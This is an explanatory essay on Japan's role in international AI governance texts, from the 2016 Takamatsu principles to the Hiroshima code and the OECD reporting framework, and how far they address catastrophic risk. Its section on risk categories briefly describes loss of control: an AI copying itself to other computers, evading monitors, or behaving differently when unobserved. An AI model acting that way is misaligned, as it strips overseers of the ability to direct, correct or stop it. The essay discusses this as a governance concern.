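# Frontier and catastrophic AI risk in Japan-led international instruments, from Takamatsu to Hiroshima

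## Japan's international AI instruments and the meaning of frontier risk

Since 2016 Japan has proposed, chaired or supported a series of international texts on the safe development of artificial intelligence (AI), none of which has legal force. The first was a set of eight draft principles that Japan handed to ministers of the Group of Seven (G7) at Takamatsu in April 2016. The best known is the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 published in October 2023 with Japan in the chair. Between those dates AI developers moved from software for narrow tasks to general-purpose models, and governments began to discuss harms on the scale of mass casualties. Whether Japan's texts did anything about such harms is disputed. The disagreement is about what kind of bodies issued the texts, what a text without legal force can achieve, and which dangers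 are at stake.

### The forums, and what a host can do

The G7 is an informal partnership of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which the European Union also takes part. It works by consensus and has no treaty or permanent secretariat, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G7*. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs states in *France's action in the G7* that the group has "no legal existence". The G7 therefore cannot pass a law or fine a company. It can publish what all its members will accept, and each member then decides at home what to do about it.

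The G7 presidency rotates each year. The government that holds it sets the priorities, hosts the leaders' summit, arranges the ministers' meetings, pays for the work and chooses the guests, so it has a good deal of power over the agenda but very little over the result. In 2016, for example, Japan revived the meeting of G7 ministers of information and communications technology (ICT), which it hosted in Takamatsu on 29–30 April. The meeting was the first of its kind in about twenty years, according to *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Japan used it to propose a study of networked AI and a discussion of possible development principles. The ministers adopted a charter, a joint declaration and an annex of joint projects. They did not adopt the eight principles, which are listed only as "distributed material"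 in the ministry's *Follow up items about documents of the 2016 G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting*.

A G7 presidency also lasts only one year. Japan held it in 2016 and 2023 and, if the rotation order holds, will not hold it again until 2030. Other governments must therefore decide whether to continue what Japan starts as host.

The Group of Twenty (G20) is a wider forum of large economies, including China, Russia, India and Brazil. It too is informal and has a rotating presidency, which Japan held in 2019. A G20 text reaches more of the countries where companies build AI, but its wording has to suit governments that agree on much less. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), by contrast, is a treaty-based body with a permanent staff in Paris. It produces research and recommendations for its mostly wealthy member states. The OECD supplied the text on which the G20 based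 its AI principles, and it now runs the reporting scheme attached to the Hiroshima code.

### Soft law, treaties and statutes

All the international texts in Japan's series are soft law, meaning agreed international or official guidance that creates no legal duty and carries no penalty. By contrast, a treaty binds the states that ratify it, and a statute, which courts can usually enforce, binds people and companies inside one country.

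Governments choose non-binding guidance because it is quick, and because a state that would refuse a treaty may still endorse it. Such guidance sometimes becomes the basis for later laws. The technology-policy blog Project DISCO cites the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, which were never binding but underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. This is a favourable example, because guidance that no parliament took up produced no such laws, and even for privacy the later laws created the duties.

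Statutes do not always give governments enforcement powers either. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 allows the government only to make inquiries and give guidance and advice. A government working group did not present a draft with duties and penalties until November 2026, as the news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

### Frontier AI and four kinds of catastrophic risk

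Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (Teramura and Iida, 2025) begins its account of the Hiroshima process with the releases of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 was a frontier model then but is now far behind the frontier. The Hiroshima texts use the phrase "advanced AI systems" for much the same thing. The code, archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023), is for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems". It sets no threshold for computing power or test scores to determine which systems count. The 2016 texts cover an older concept, the "AI network system", which is a communications system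 that has AI among its components.

Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large and hard-to-reverse harm, such as mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure. A biased hiring tool can do serious damage, but a court can order compensation and the company can withdraw the tool. Those remedies come too late after a catastrophe, so debates about catastrophic risk are mostly about what developers must do before release.

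It helps to keep four kinds apart, because they call for different safeguards.

The first is weapons misuse, the risk that AI makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons easier to obtain or use. A lack of knowledge and practical skill has held back many would-be attackers, and a model that answers expert questions could supply some of both. A developer can screen users, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

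Cyberattack is also a form of misuse, but a model's ability to find software flaws is as useful to engineers who repair them as to intruders who exploit them. A developer who removes that ability takes it from both. The harm becomes catastrophic when the target is critical infrastructure such as a power grid or a hospital network.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, perhaps because it has copied itself to other computers or learned to evade the people who monitor it. This can happen without a malicious user, so screening customers does not prevent it. The developer has to find out how the model itself behaves, including when it appears to be unobserved.

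The last category is failures that spread from one system to others. Suppose that hundreds of banks rely on one model and it makes the same mistake in all of them within the same hour. The damage would already have spread, even though nobody had attacked anything and every operator could still turn the model off. A company that tests only its own product will tend to miss this danger because it lies in the connections between products.

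These kinds of risk can overlap. An AI system outside human control might carry out a cyberattack, which might set off a spreading failure. But a government can address one kind and overlook another. At an online meeting on 20 October 2026, G7 digital ministers discussed frontier AI under France's presidency. The chair's statement put the risks in two groups, according to the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. One group covered cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The other covered malicious use, for cyber activity or for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. Spreading failures had no group of their own, although the Hiroshima code of 2023 had included chain reactions in its list of risks.

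### The instruments and Japan's part in each

| Date | Instrument | Forum and presidency | Japan's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–30 April 2016 | Takamatsu proposal: eight draft principles for AI research and development | G7 ICT ministers, under Japan | Proposed it; the ministers did not adopt it |
| 8–9 June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | G20 ministers at Tsukuba, ahead of the Osaka summit, under Japan | Chaired; the text came from the OECD |
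| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima guiding principles and Hiroshima code | G7 leaders, under Japan | Chaired |
| 1 December 2023 | Hiroshima policy framework | G7 digital ministers, under Japan | Chaired |
| 7 February 2025 | Reporting framework for the code | OECD, after G7 talks under Italy in 2024 | Supported |
| 28 May 2026; first reports public on 2 October 2026 | Reporting framework, version 2.0 | OECD, during France's G7 presidency | Supported |

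The G20 AI principles are the clearest case of Japan chairing a text it had not written. In May 2019, the OECD's then 36 members and six other countries adopted AI principles, which China and Russia did not sign (The Japan Times, 2019). AI had never been on the G20's agenda before Japan presented the OECD's work at that year's ministerial meeting. In the G20's *Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019), the ministers accepted "non-binding" principles "drawn from the OECD Recommendation". Japan thereby gained China's and Russia's support for principles based on the OECD's.

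Japan played a larger part in 2023. The G7 leaders, meeting at Hiroshima on 19–21 May, told their ministers to set up a process on generative AI by the end of the year. According to Teramura and Iida's summary, the leaders suggested governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as topics. On 30 October the leaders welcomed eleven guiding principles and a code that gives developers specific steps under each principle. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they called on developers to commit to the code and told ministers to speed up work on a broader policy framework. The topics suggested in May did not include weapons or loss of control, so the code's references to severe risks were added during the five months of drafting.

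The ministers agreed that framework on 1 December. It has four parts: an OECD report on generative AI, a version of the principles for everyone who works with AI, the code itself, and a programme of joint projects. The wider version of the principles adds a twelfth, on responsible use, digital literacy and sharing information about risks. Some accounts confuse the October and December dates. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), dates the framework to 30 October in one passage and to December in another. December is correct, because the leaders were still asking for the framework on 30 October.

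Italy then took over the G7 presidency, and the group turned to how to tell whether developers were following the code. It settled on a questionnaire under seven headings, from risk identification to "human and global interests". On 7 February 2025 the OECD opened the questionnaire on its website, where it publishes the answers of developers who choose to respond (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Launch of the "Reporting Framework" for the International Code of Conduct*, 2025). *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) describes the scheme as the OECD's response to a request from the G7.

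Japan contributed in these years mostly by recruiting companies and governments. Seven Japanese companies had promised to take part by launch day. Japan had also started the Friends Group, a voluntary group of governments that support the Hiroshima texts, in May 2024. By August 2026 its list had 69 countries and the European Union, by 春夏冬's count. The OECD announced a pilot of the revised questionnaire at the group's second in-person meeting, in Tokyo in March 2026, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications in *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*.

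Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, and the first 31 reports under it became public on 2 October. In its launch announcement, the OECD (2026) presented the revision as a way to extend the scheme beyond large model developers, especially to small and medium-sized firms. That may well be good for the scheme, but its value for frontier risk is less clear, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and more reports might not mean that more of those companies take part.

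### Five questions for judging a text

A text's date and its chair reveal little about how far it bears on a catastrophe. Five questions get closer to that:

1. Is the risk in the text by name?
2. Who must act?
3. Is there a risk threshold, meaning a level of capability or danger, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows from a breach?

A hypothetical clause might read, "Developers of advanced AI should take appropriate measures against serious risks." This answers only the second question, by identifying developers as the ones who should act. "Serious risks" could mean an epidemic or a lawsuit, so a company that worked only on copyright could fairly claim to comply. The word "appropriate" leaves the decision to the developer, who would also lose money from a delay. The clause provides for no checks, and no consequences for a developer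 who does nothing.

If the drafters replaced "serious risks" with "the risk that a model helps an untrained person to make a biological weapon", the developer would know what to test for. The drafters could then specify a test in which untrained volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for the task, some with the model and some with only a search engine. They could also set a risk threshold by requiring the developer to hold the model back if the first group succeeds more often by a stated margin. Two people who disagree about AI in general could then look at the same results and reach the same decision. A further sentence could invite a public institute to repeat the test, so that the developer is not the only one evaluating its model. All of these additions could appear in soft law, but a fine for releasing the model despite the result would need a statute.

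Real texts are harder to assess. A phrase such as "the most advanced AI systems" identifies which developers the text is for, but doesn't set a threshold at which they should stop. Checking ranges from a company's description of its own practice to an inspection by an outsider with access to the model. Even without a law, a company that breaches a text can lose money if customers or investors read its published answers and go elsewhere.

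Defenders of vague wording have a point that it lasts longer and is easier for seven governments to accept, but a developer under commercial pressure can also read it as permission. A number that suited the models of 2023 might be useless for those of 2026, whereas "appropriate" would still apply.

The lack of penalties in the Japanese-led texts is therefore unsurprising, because the G7 and the G20 have no power to impose them. A missing threshold is harder to excuse, because soft law can include one. Where a text lacks a threshold, either the drafters did not think of it or some government involved in the negotiations did not want one.

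## Three views of what Japan's diplomacy achieved

A missing threshold is a fault only if the drafters could have included one. Much of the argument over Japan's diplomacy is therefore about alternatives, mainly what governments and developers would have done about frontier risk without the Hiroshima code. Some think they would have done less, and that Japan helped. Others suspect they might have done more, because the code gave them an easy way to appear to be acting. They might also have done much the same.

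Hardly anyone holds one of these views without qualification. The most thorough academic defence of the code includes the complaint that it is too vague to be of much practical use. An advocacy group that calls for binding law also belongs to the code's official community of supporters.

### A voluntary text as the best on offer

The case that Japan helped runs roughly as follows.

1. In 2023 Washington, Brussels and Tokyo could all accept a common text on advanced AI only if it had no legal force.
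2. Without a voluntary text, then, the G7 would have had no common text at all.
3. The text that Japan steered through put weapons and loss of control before heads of government within months.
4. The G7 can revise the text later, and governments can build laws on it.

Therefore governments were better placed to deal with frontier risk than they would have been without Japan's work.

The G7 governments differed in how they regulated AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), two legal scholars in Japan, reviewed each member's AI policies in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The European Union was building a comprehensive statute and Canada was working on one, while the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan preferred lighter rules for particular sectors. EU lawmakers were themselves still struggling over foundation models (large models that developers adapt to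 many uses) when the code came out, the Australian magazine Information Age reported. The G7 accommodated these differences by leaving implementation open. Jurisdictions "may take their unique approaches to implementing these actions", according to a clause quoted in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

That clause probably made agreement possible, but it also shows how little the governments had to agree on. In *G7 Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct on Artificial Intelligence*, written the week the texts were published, the law scholar Sanchez-Graells found it striking that the EU and the UK could both support them while taking nearly opposite approaches to regulation.

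The premise about what governments would accept explains why the code has no penalties, but not why it has no threshold. Defenders can answer that nobody knew in 2023 where to set one. Nearly two years later, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) still said it was unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. That is a fair answer to critics who wanted a number. But the G7 could have asked each developer to choose its own threshold in advance and publish it, without having to agree on a number.

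Japan's government emphasizes that it was first. In *The Hiroshima AI Process* (2024), an article on its official website, it calls the package agreed in December 2023, some seven months after the Hiroshima summit, the "world's first international framework". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the OECD's principles date from 2019 and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, issued a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Habuka and Socol de la Osa make the safer claim that the package was the first of its kind from the democratic leaders of the G7.

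For frontier risk, the code's content matters more than its record. Its long list of risks includes models that copy themselves and AI that lowers the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Leaders who accepted the list agreed only that developers should look into each risk. Information Age therefore went too far in calling the inclusion of these two dangers a "tacit endorsement" of the controversial idea that AI might threaten humanity as nuclear war does. Still, officials could cite the list when colleagues doubted that self-replicating models were a serious subject. Frontier safety researchers have taken the code seriously too. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) lists it among the efforts to develop sound risk management, alongside the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

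The G7 leaders promised in October 2023 that the texts would be "reviewed and updated as necessary". The OECD has kept working on the reporting scheme. Brookings' *On the Road to the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records a Washington event in January 2026 where Audrey Plonk, the OECD's deputy director for science, technology and innovation, described the work. She said that the field was still taking shape when the G7 negotiated the process, and that the original questionnaire was for developers of advanced systems. The OECD was now preparing a lighter version for smaller companies and for deployers, the organisations that use other people's models.

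This is evidence that the machinery around the code can change. It is weaker evidence that the G7 will tighten the code itself.

### How guidance without legal force could work

Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe several ways the code might affect behaviour. A company may follow it as part of ordinary good management, or to prepare early for a similar law it expects. A customer can write the code into a contract, so that a supplier who ignores it is in breach. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent can use the code as a guide to what careful developers do.

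Governments can also refer to the code in their own rules or copy its content. If several do, a developer that works in all of their markets has one set of practices to learn, which is roughly what the two scholars mean by interoperability. They think the G7 is well suited to promoting this because most of the global companies that develop advanced AI are based in member countries.

At the Brookings event, Cameron Kerry, who has run a long project there on international AI cooperation, gave a similar account. He compared AI governance to the internet, a network of networks in which principles move from one body to the next. On this view, a weak text can matter a good deal if stronger institutions adopt it. However, they may not adopt it, or may adopt only the parts they like.

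The strongest evidence that soft law can constrain companies comes from Japan itself. The Japanese government put the Hiroshima principles into its *AI Guidelines for Business* of April 2024, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa note. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no binding AI law among the five Japanese instruments it examined, but a Japanese interviewee explained that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and that the pressure on them comes through sourcing, bidding and procurement. This is one person's account, although it fits what others write about Japanese administration. It also has limited bearing on frontier risk, because American companies build the leading models and a Japanese ministry has much less influence over them.

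Keita Azuma, head of international affairs at Japan's AI Safety Institute, told the Brookings audience why foreign companies might cooperate anyway. Azuma said that clearer definitions would make company reports more meaningful to the public, and that trust in the market could then give companies an incentive to be open. Azuma also said that safety and governance do not have to come at the expense of innovation or competitiveness.

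That may well work for ordinary product quality. A bank buying a chatbot cares whether it gives customers wrong answers, and will pay more for one that doesn't. The bank has far less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen, because it would bear almost none of the harm. Market trust is therefore likely to be weakest as a safeguard against catastrophic risks.

### What the code's supporters want changed

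Habuka and Socol de la Osa write that the code's "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility", and they end the article with proposals for a second version of the code.

They first propose that the G7 adopt a shared glossary and define which systems count as "advanced", perhaps by the computation used in training, the size and quality of the data, or the kinds of input and output. At present, a developer could dispute whether the code covers its system. The G7 would then sort systems by their potential for harm, drawing on the EU AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Companies would use standard formats to report on their systems in general and on particular incidents.

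Their proposals on checking go further, suggesting that the G7 could set up certification for high-risk advanced systems, with assessments before and after release, and agree on common procedures for repeated audits. The two scholars also want remedies for people whom AI harms, including quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. They suggest that governments discuss shifting the burden of proof, so that victims would no longer have to show exactly how a system caused the damage. They would also extend the code to deployers and users, and add guidance for governments' own use of AI.

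Certification before release would matter a great deal for catastrophic risk, because it is the only item on the list that could stop a dangerous model from reaching the public. Audits would also help, but remedies would come too late.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa want the code to include a comprehensive list of typical AI risks. Their examples are false outputs, deepfakes, copyright infringement, lost jobs, environmental damage, bias and loss of privacy. They do not mention weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure or loss of control, which is understandable because their main concern is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the omission means that the G7 could make the code much more specific, as its supporters suggest, and leave it hardly any stricter about catastrophic risks.

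Other sympathetic readers have found the code just as unfinished. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in early 2024 that officials in the United States, Japan and the EU had found the G7's work helpful. But in *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, which the Japanese government helped to fund, they called the eleven principles "too vague for AI developers to subscribe to or implement" without further detail. They recommended more work on the code, with advice from industry and monitoring by the OECD.

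### Voluntary promises and rare disasters

The argument that the Hiroshima code diluted the governance of frontier risk starts from a general problem with voluntary promises. In 2026, Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo reviewed Japan's policy of promoting AI and cautioned that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare, high-impact events, according to KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*. They were writing about Japan's domestic law, but the Hiroshima code has the same problem.

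A made-up example shows why. Suppose that a safety test delays each year's new model by three weeks, and that a developer who skips it runs a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a disaster. A developer that skips the test every year for ten years saves thirty weeks, which its rivals will notice, and has about a 98 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster. Reputation keeps many voluntary schemes honest, but it depends on failures that people can see, and here there would probably be none before the disaster itself. Most of the damage would also fall on people who never dealt with the company.

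Sanchez-Graells argues that the Hiroshima code does little to correct this. Under the code, organisations should act in proportion to the risks, but the G7 gave no method for assessing risks or sorting them into levels, so each company is left to judge its own.

Sanchez-Graells also called the eleven principles a "mixed bag". Under the ninth, for example, developers should prioritise AI for problems such as the climate crisis, health and education. Sanchez-Graells argued that few current developers could show that they do this, unless it is enough to say that a general-purpose model might be useful for anything. Another principle covers personal data and intellectual property, where companies already have legal duties, yet the reminder to obey the law reads like an afterthought. Sanchez-Graells thought the list could be reduced to five subjects: risk management, transparency, information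 about incidents, security, and the labelling of AI-generated content.

A long list makes it easier to neglect frontier risk. A developer can write at length about watermarks, education and standards while doing very little about weapons, and a casual reader will still think the company is responsible. Politicians can also choose which risks to stress. When the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, presented the Hiroshima work at the OECD in May 2024, his example of AI's "dark side" was disinformation, GZERO Media reported. The speech shows how easily a text with many aims can become associated with the most familiar of them, though one speech to a general audience does not prove that Japan had lost interest in severe risks.

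Put together, the argument looks like this:

1. A safeguard against a rare disaster works only if developers keep to it when it is expensive.
2. The code leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, and nobody has to check their decisions.
3. Companies and governments gain public credit by supporting the code, whatever they do afterwards.
4. The code's many aims make it easier to neglect the severe risks without attracting notice.
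5. The credit and the activity reduce the pressure for stricter rules.

Therefore the governance of frontier risk is weaker than it would have been without the code.

The argument needs the fifth premise to show that the text is harmful and not just inadequate. If that premise is false, the others show only that the text does too little, which is no reason to prefer having no text. The critics mostly do not claim that it is harmful. CAIDP, the advocacy group whose chronology of the process appeared earlier, told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. It asked for enforceable laws and a duty to terminate AI systems that evade human control, a stronger demand on loss of control than anything Habuka and Socol de la Osa propose. But the same statement praised the Hiroshima process as critical progress, and later that year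 the group joined its Partners' Community. CAIDP evidently regards the code as a foundation for law rather than a substitute for it.

Researchers from Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, were similarly mild. They found the company reports too general and hard to verify, and recommended a clearer account of how reporting is supposed to lead to better conduct. The objection also has little visible support among legislators. The members of the European Parliament who spoke to Allen and Adamson wanted the G7 to develop the code further, and said it had inspired parts of the EU AI Act.

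Sanchez-Graells comes closest to the full argument, warning that vague principles leave gaps that industry can fill through technical standards, which moves decisions about regulation from governments to companies. But Sanchez-Graells also pointed out that the G7 presented the principles as a stopgap for organisations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The G7 leaders therefore did not, at least on paper, offer the code as a replacement for law.

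However, stopgaps often last, and this one might crowd out something better. Plonk told the Brookings audience that the OECD would like governments with voluntary commitments to use its reporting framework "instead of creating new things". That would help companies that now answer several overlapping questionnaires. But if a government was about to write a new voluntary scheme for frontier models, with thresholds and outside tests, and adopted a general questionnaire instead, the code would have done damage without delaying any law.

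### Japan as convener

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from leading American AI companies. The following week Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, and Gina Raimondo, the secretary of commerce, wrote in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that Washington would work through the "Japan-led Hiroshima Process to expand and internationalise these commitments". Their article is the best evidence for the possibility that Japan supplied only the chair, the venue and the name, while the substance came from elsewhere.

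The timing fits, since weapons were absent from the G7 leaders' suggested topics in May but appear two months later in Blinken and Raimondo's article, which lists the spread of knowledge about how to make a bioweapon or conduct a cyberattack among AI's hazards. Japan's plan for the autumn seems to have had a different emphasis. According to *Japan’s plan for the G7 AI Hiroshima Process*, a summary by the consultancy Access Partnership, the draft code was likely to cover basic corporate responsibilities, disclosure and the management of content, and to distinguish between AI developers, providers and users.

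This is suggestive, but a consultancy's summary of a plan is weaker evidence than the negotiating record would be. The British government was also preparing a summit on frontier AI that autumn, so the language on severe risks need not have come from Washington.

The reaction of American developers supports the same view. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* mentions that the company had already signed the White House commitments in July. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) quotes Anthropic's November 2023 announcement that the G7 code would inform its work "alongside the White House Commitments". Companies that had just made similar commitments had little to lose by welcoming the G7 code.

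*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that companies had not signed on to the G7 code as they had to some national commitments, though it might still become the basis for a global agreement. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) goes further and says that signatories of the Seoul commitments had not explicitly endorsed the code. That is too strong, since Anthropic signed those commitments and had declared its support for the code a year earlier. But a statement of support is easier to give than a signature, and it leaves a company freer to change its mind.

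The code's other main source was the OECD principles of 2019, which the G7 openly built on. Forrester's *The G7 AI Guidelines*, a business consultancy's assessment published the same week as the new texts, judged that they added only incrementally to those principles. Sanchez-Graells likewise thought that the texts' general declarations went little, if at all, beyond existing commitments.

Nobody seems to have argued this view from beginning to end. Blinken and Raimondo were certainly not trying to belittle an ally. It is best treated as a hypothesis, which would need three premises:

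1. The main safety measures in the code already existed in the OECD principles, in the White House commitments or in drafts from Washington and Brussels.
2. The developers of frontier models had accepted those measures before October 2023, and did not change course because of the code.
3. Governments that later made binding rules did so for reasons of their own.

If all three hold, frontier AI in 2026 would look about the same had another country chaired the G7 in 2023.

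Japanese officials would dispute the first premise, because in their account the OECD principles owe something to Japan. One of them, Yoichi Iida, chaired the G7 working group on information technology in 2016, the G20's digital economy task force in 2019 and the Hiroshima working group in 2023, according to a conference profile from Asia Tech x Singapore. In *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI*, a set of slides from June 2024, Iida traced a line from the Takamatsu proposal through later G7 meetings and the OECD to the G20 principles. Kerry gave much the same account at Brookings. Iida has an obvious interest in this account, and the order of events doesn't prove that the Takamatsu proposal led to the later principles. Even so, chairing three groups in seven years gives an official a lot of influence over which draft the others discuss.

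A larger difficulty is that we can infer little about a text's effect from where its wording came from. Suppose every sentence on severe risk came from Washington. The White House commitments were promises by a few companies to one president, and the next president could ignore them. Once the G7 adopted similar language, seven governments and the EU had endorsed it, and a change of administration in one country would not be enough to undo that. Allen and Adamson observed that Japanese officials kept staffing and supporting the process after Japan's presidency ended. If that work kept the text in use, Japan's diplomacy had an effect even if Japan wrote none of the language on severe risk.

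### Five factual questions

The three views depend partly on how 2023 would have gone with a different G7 host, which no one can test. But they also depend on factual claims that can be checked, at least in part, against the documents and later events.

1. Did Japan's early concern with human control disappear on the way to Hiroshima? The Takamatsu proposal of 2016 included a principle of controllability. If later negotiators dropped or softened it to win more signatures, that supports the charge of dilution. If it survived into the OECD and G20 principles, Japan contributed more than a meeting room.

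2. What does the code actually require of a developer in the face of a severe risk? The answer depends on its verbs and qualifications as well as on its list of dangers. A comparison with the White House commitments would also show how much of the language was new.

3. Did companies change what they do? A report that describes practices from before October 2023 fits the view that little changed, while a new test or a delayed release that a company traces to the code would be evidence that it helped. The Brookings researchers recommended that companies explain how reporting had altered their practices, which suggests that few had done so.

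4. Did the policy of promoting AI at home weaken what Japan asked for abroad? CSIS has published material for both answers. CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* described a "markedly more cautious stance" on regulation in an official Japanese report of February 2025, after more ambitious plans the year before. CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action*, which appeared after the AI Promotion Act, called Japan's position "consistent and stable". Both could be true if the government's plans for domestic law changed while its diplomacy did not.

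5. Did the code help binding rules or delay them? Supporters can point to the European legislators who said they had borrowed from it. To make the opposite case, a critic would need to find a government that put off a law, or settled for a weaker one, because the code already existed. Japan is the natural place to look, since it championed the voluntary approach for years and had a draft with duties and penalties only in November 2026.

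## Human control of AI from Takamatsu in 2016 to the G20 in 2019

Japan already had a concern about loss of control that its negotiators could water down. Two weeks before the G7 ministers met at Takamatsu in April 2016, an expert panel at Japan's communications ministry published a list of ways to keep AI under human control, some of them taken from a book about superintelligent machines. The ministers adopted nothing from the list. Three years later the G20 accepted principles with a fair amount about safety but only one short phrase about human control.

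Journalists had expected something firmer. According to The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), a report from Tokyo the day after the panel published its list, the government wanted international rules that developers would have to follow. People would have to be able to stop an AI program that got out of control and correct its "wrong trains of thought", and the program would need defences against takeover by intruders.

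### The one-page handout

The document that Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister and later prime minister, gave her counterparts was milder. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* is a single page. It contains a call to begin discussing an international guideline, with the OECD's guidelines on privacy and security as a reference, and eight principles for the research and development of AI that will join a network:

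1. Transparency: people can explain and verify what the AI network system does.
2. User assistance: the system helps its users and gives them suitable chances to choose.
3. Controllability: humans can control the system.
4. Security: the system is robust and dependable.
5. Safety: the system does not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties.
6. Privacy: the system does not infringe the privacy of users and third parties.
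7. Ethics: researchers respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
8. Accountability: researchers and developers answer to users and others with a stake in the system.

The third principle reads, in full, "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". The security principle also uses "ensuring", but developers would only be "giving consideration" to safety and privacy. The Japanese original uses two different verbs in the same way, so the difference is not a translation error. On paper, the duty to keep AI controllable was therefore stronger than the duty to keep it from killing anyone. One possible reason is that no engineer can promise that a machine will never hurt a person, whereas a means of control seems like something an engineer can build in.

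Controllability, security and safety also depend on one another. Control requires security, because even a perfect off switch does not keep a robot under its owner's control if an intruder has taken over the switch. Control matters mainly for safety, since an uncontrolled machine might injure people.

The page covers perhaps one and a half of the five questions for judging a text. It refers to loss of control only by implication. The principles on ethics and accountability mention researchers and developers, but no one in particular has to ensure controllability. The page includes no threshold, check or consequence. These gaps would be serious in a finished code, but Takaichi was asking only for a discussion.

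A more serious gap is weapons misuse. Under the safety principle, the *system* must not endanger third parties. That rule fits a robot that runs someone over, but it is much less suited to a program that does nothing dangerous itself but explains to its user how to culture a pathogen.

### What the ministers adopted

In their joint declaration, the G7 ICT Ministers (2016) covered AI in one paragraph, along with robotics, big data, 5G mobile networks and the Internet of Things. They encouraged research on all of these and planned to ensure that their policies would be technology-neutral and take account of the technologies' "broader societal and economic implications". The declaration treats privacy and cybersecurity as general internet issues, and it does not mention human control of AI.

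One entry in the annex, a list of projects that one or more governments offered to the others, reflects Takaichi's principles. In it, Japan, Germany and Italy welcomed a joint study of services that use networked AI, autonomous systems and robots. The three would discuss and share information on "possible principles in development of networked AI". Of the two neighbouring entries, one is about promoting the Internet of Things and the other is about a European project on the human brain.

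Only three of the seven countries put their names to the item, not including the United States or the United Kingdom. DeepMind, the Google laboratory whose program had just beaten one of the world's best Go players, was in London, and Google was American. A study without those two governments was unlikely to affect the most capable systems of the day.

Japanese accounts are more positive. Tsuchiya (2018) told a United Nations forum on the information society that the participating countries agreed to Takaichi's proposal. This is true if the proposal was to discuss the eight principles, which is less than supporting them. The Japan Times was more precise at the time, reporting Takaichi's statement that she had general support in calling for further talks.

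At the closing press conference, Takaichi twice repeated the prediction that AI would some day match human intelligence (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference*, 2016). She saw in it a hope for human prosperity and a need for development principles, but didn't mention loss of control. When a reporter asked Edward Vaizey, the British minister, about the eight rules, he called Japan's approach "very sensible" and said that Britain would like to help refine them, although Britain had not joined the item in the annex.

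The idea remained in Japanese policy for a while. On 2 June the Cabinet approved a growth strategy that mentions transparency and controllability as examples of what AI developers should bear in mind and includes a promise to promote discussion of international principles. In a follow-up to Takamatsu, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications made studying development principles one of its priorities for 2017.

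### What the experts meant by control

The reasoning behind the handout is in two long reports by a panel called ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議. The interim report, *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016), came out on 15 April, and the final report, *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016), on 20 June. The ministry had set up the panel in February under Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo, and its members included engineers, philosophers, lawyers and economists.

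The panel expected AI to spread in four stages. First, separate AIs would help individual people. Second, AIs would form networks and begin to automatically coordinate parts of society, such as traffic. Third, the networks would extend human bodies and minds. Fourth, people and AI network systems would coexist.

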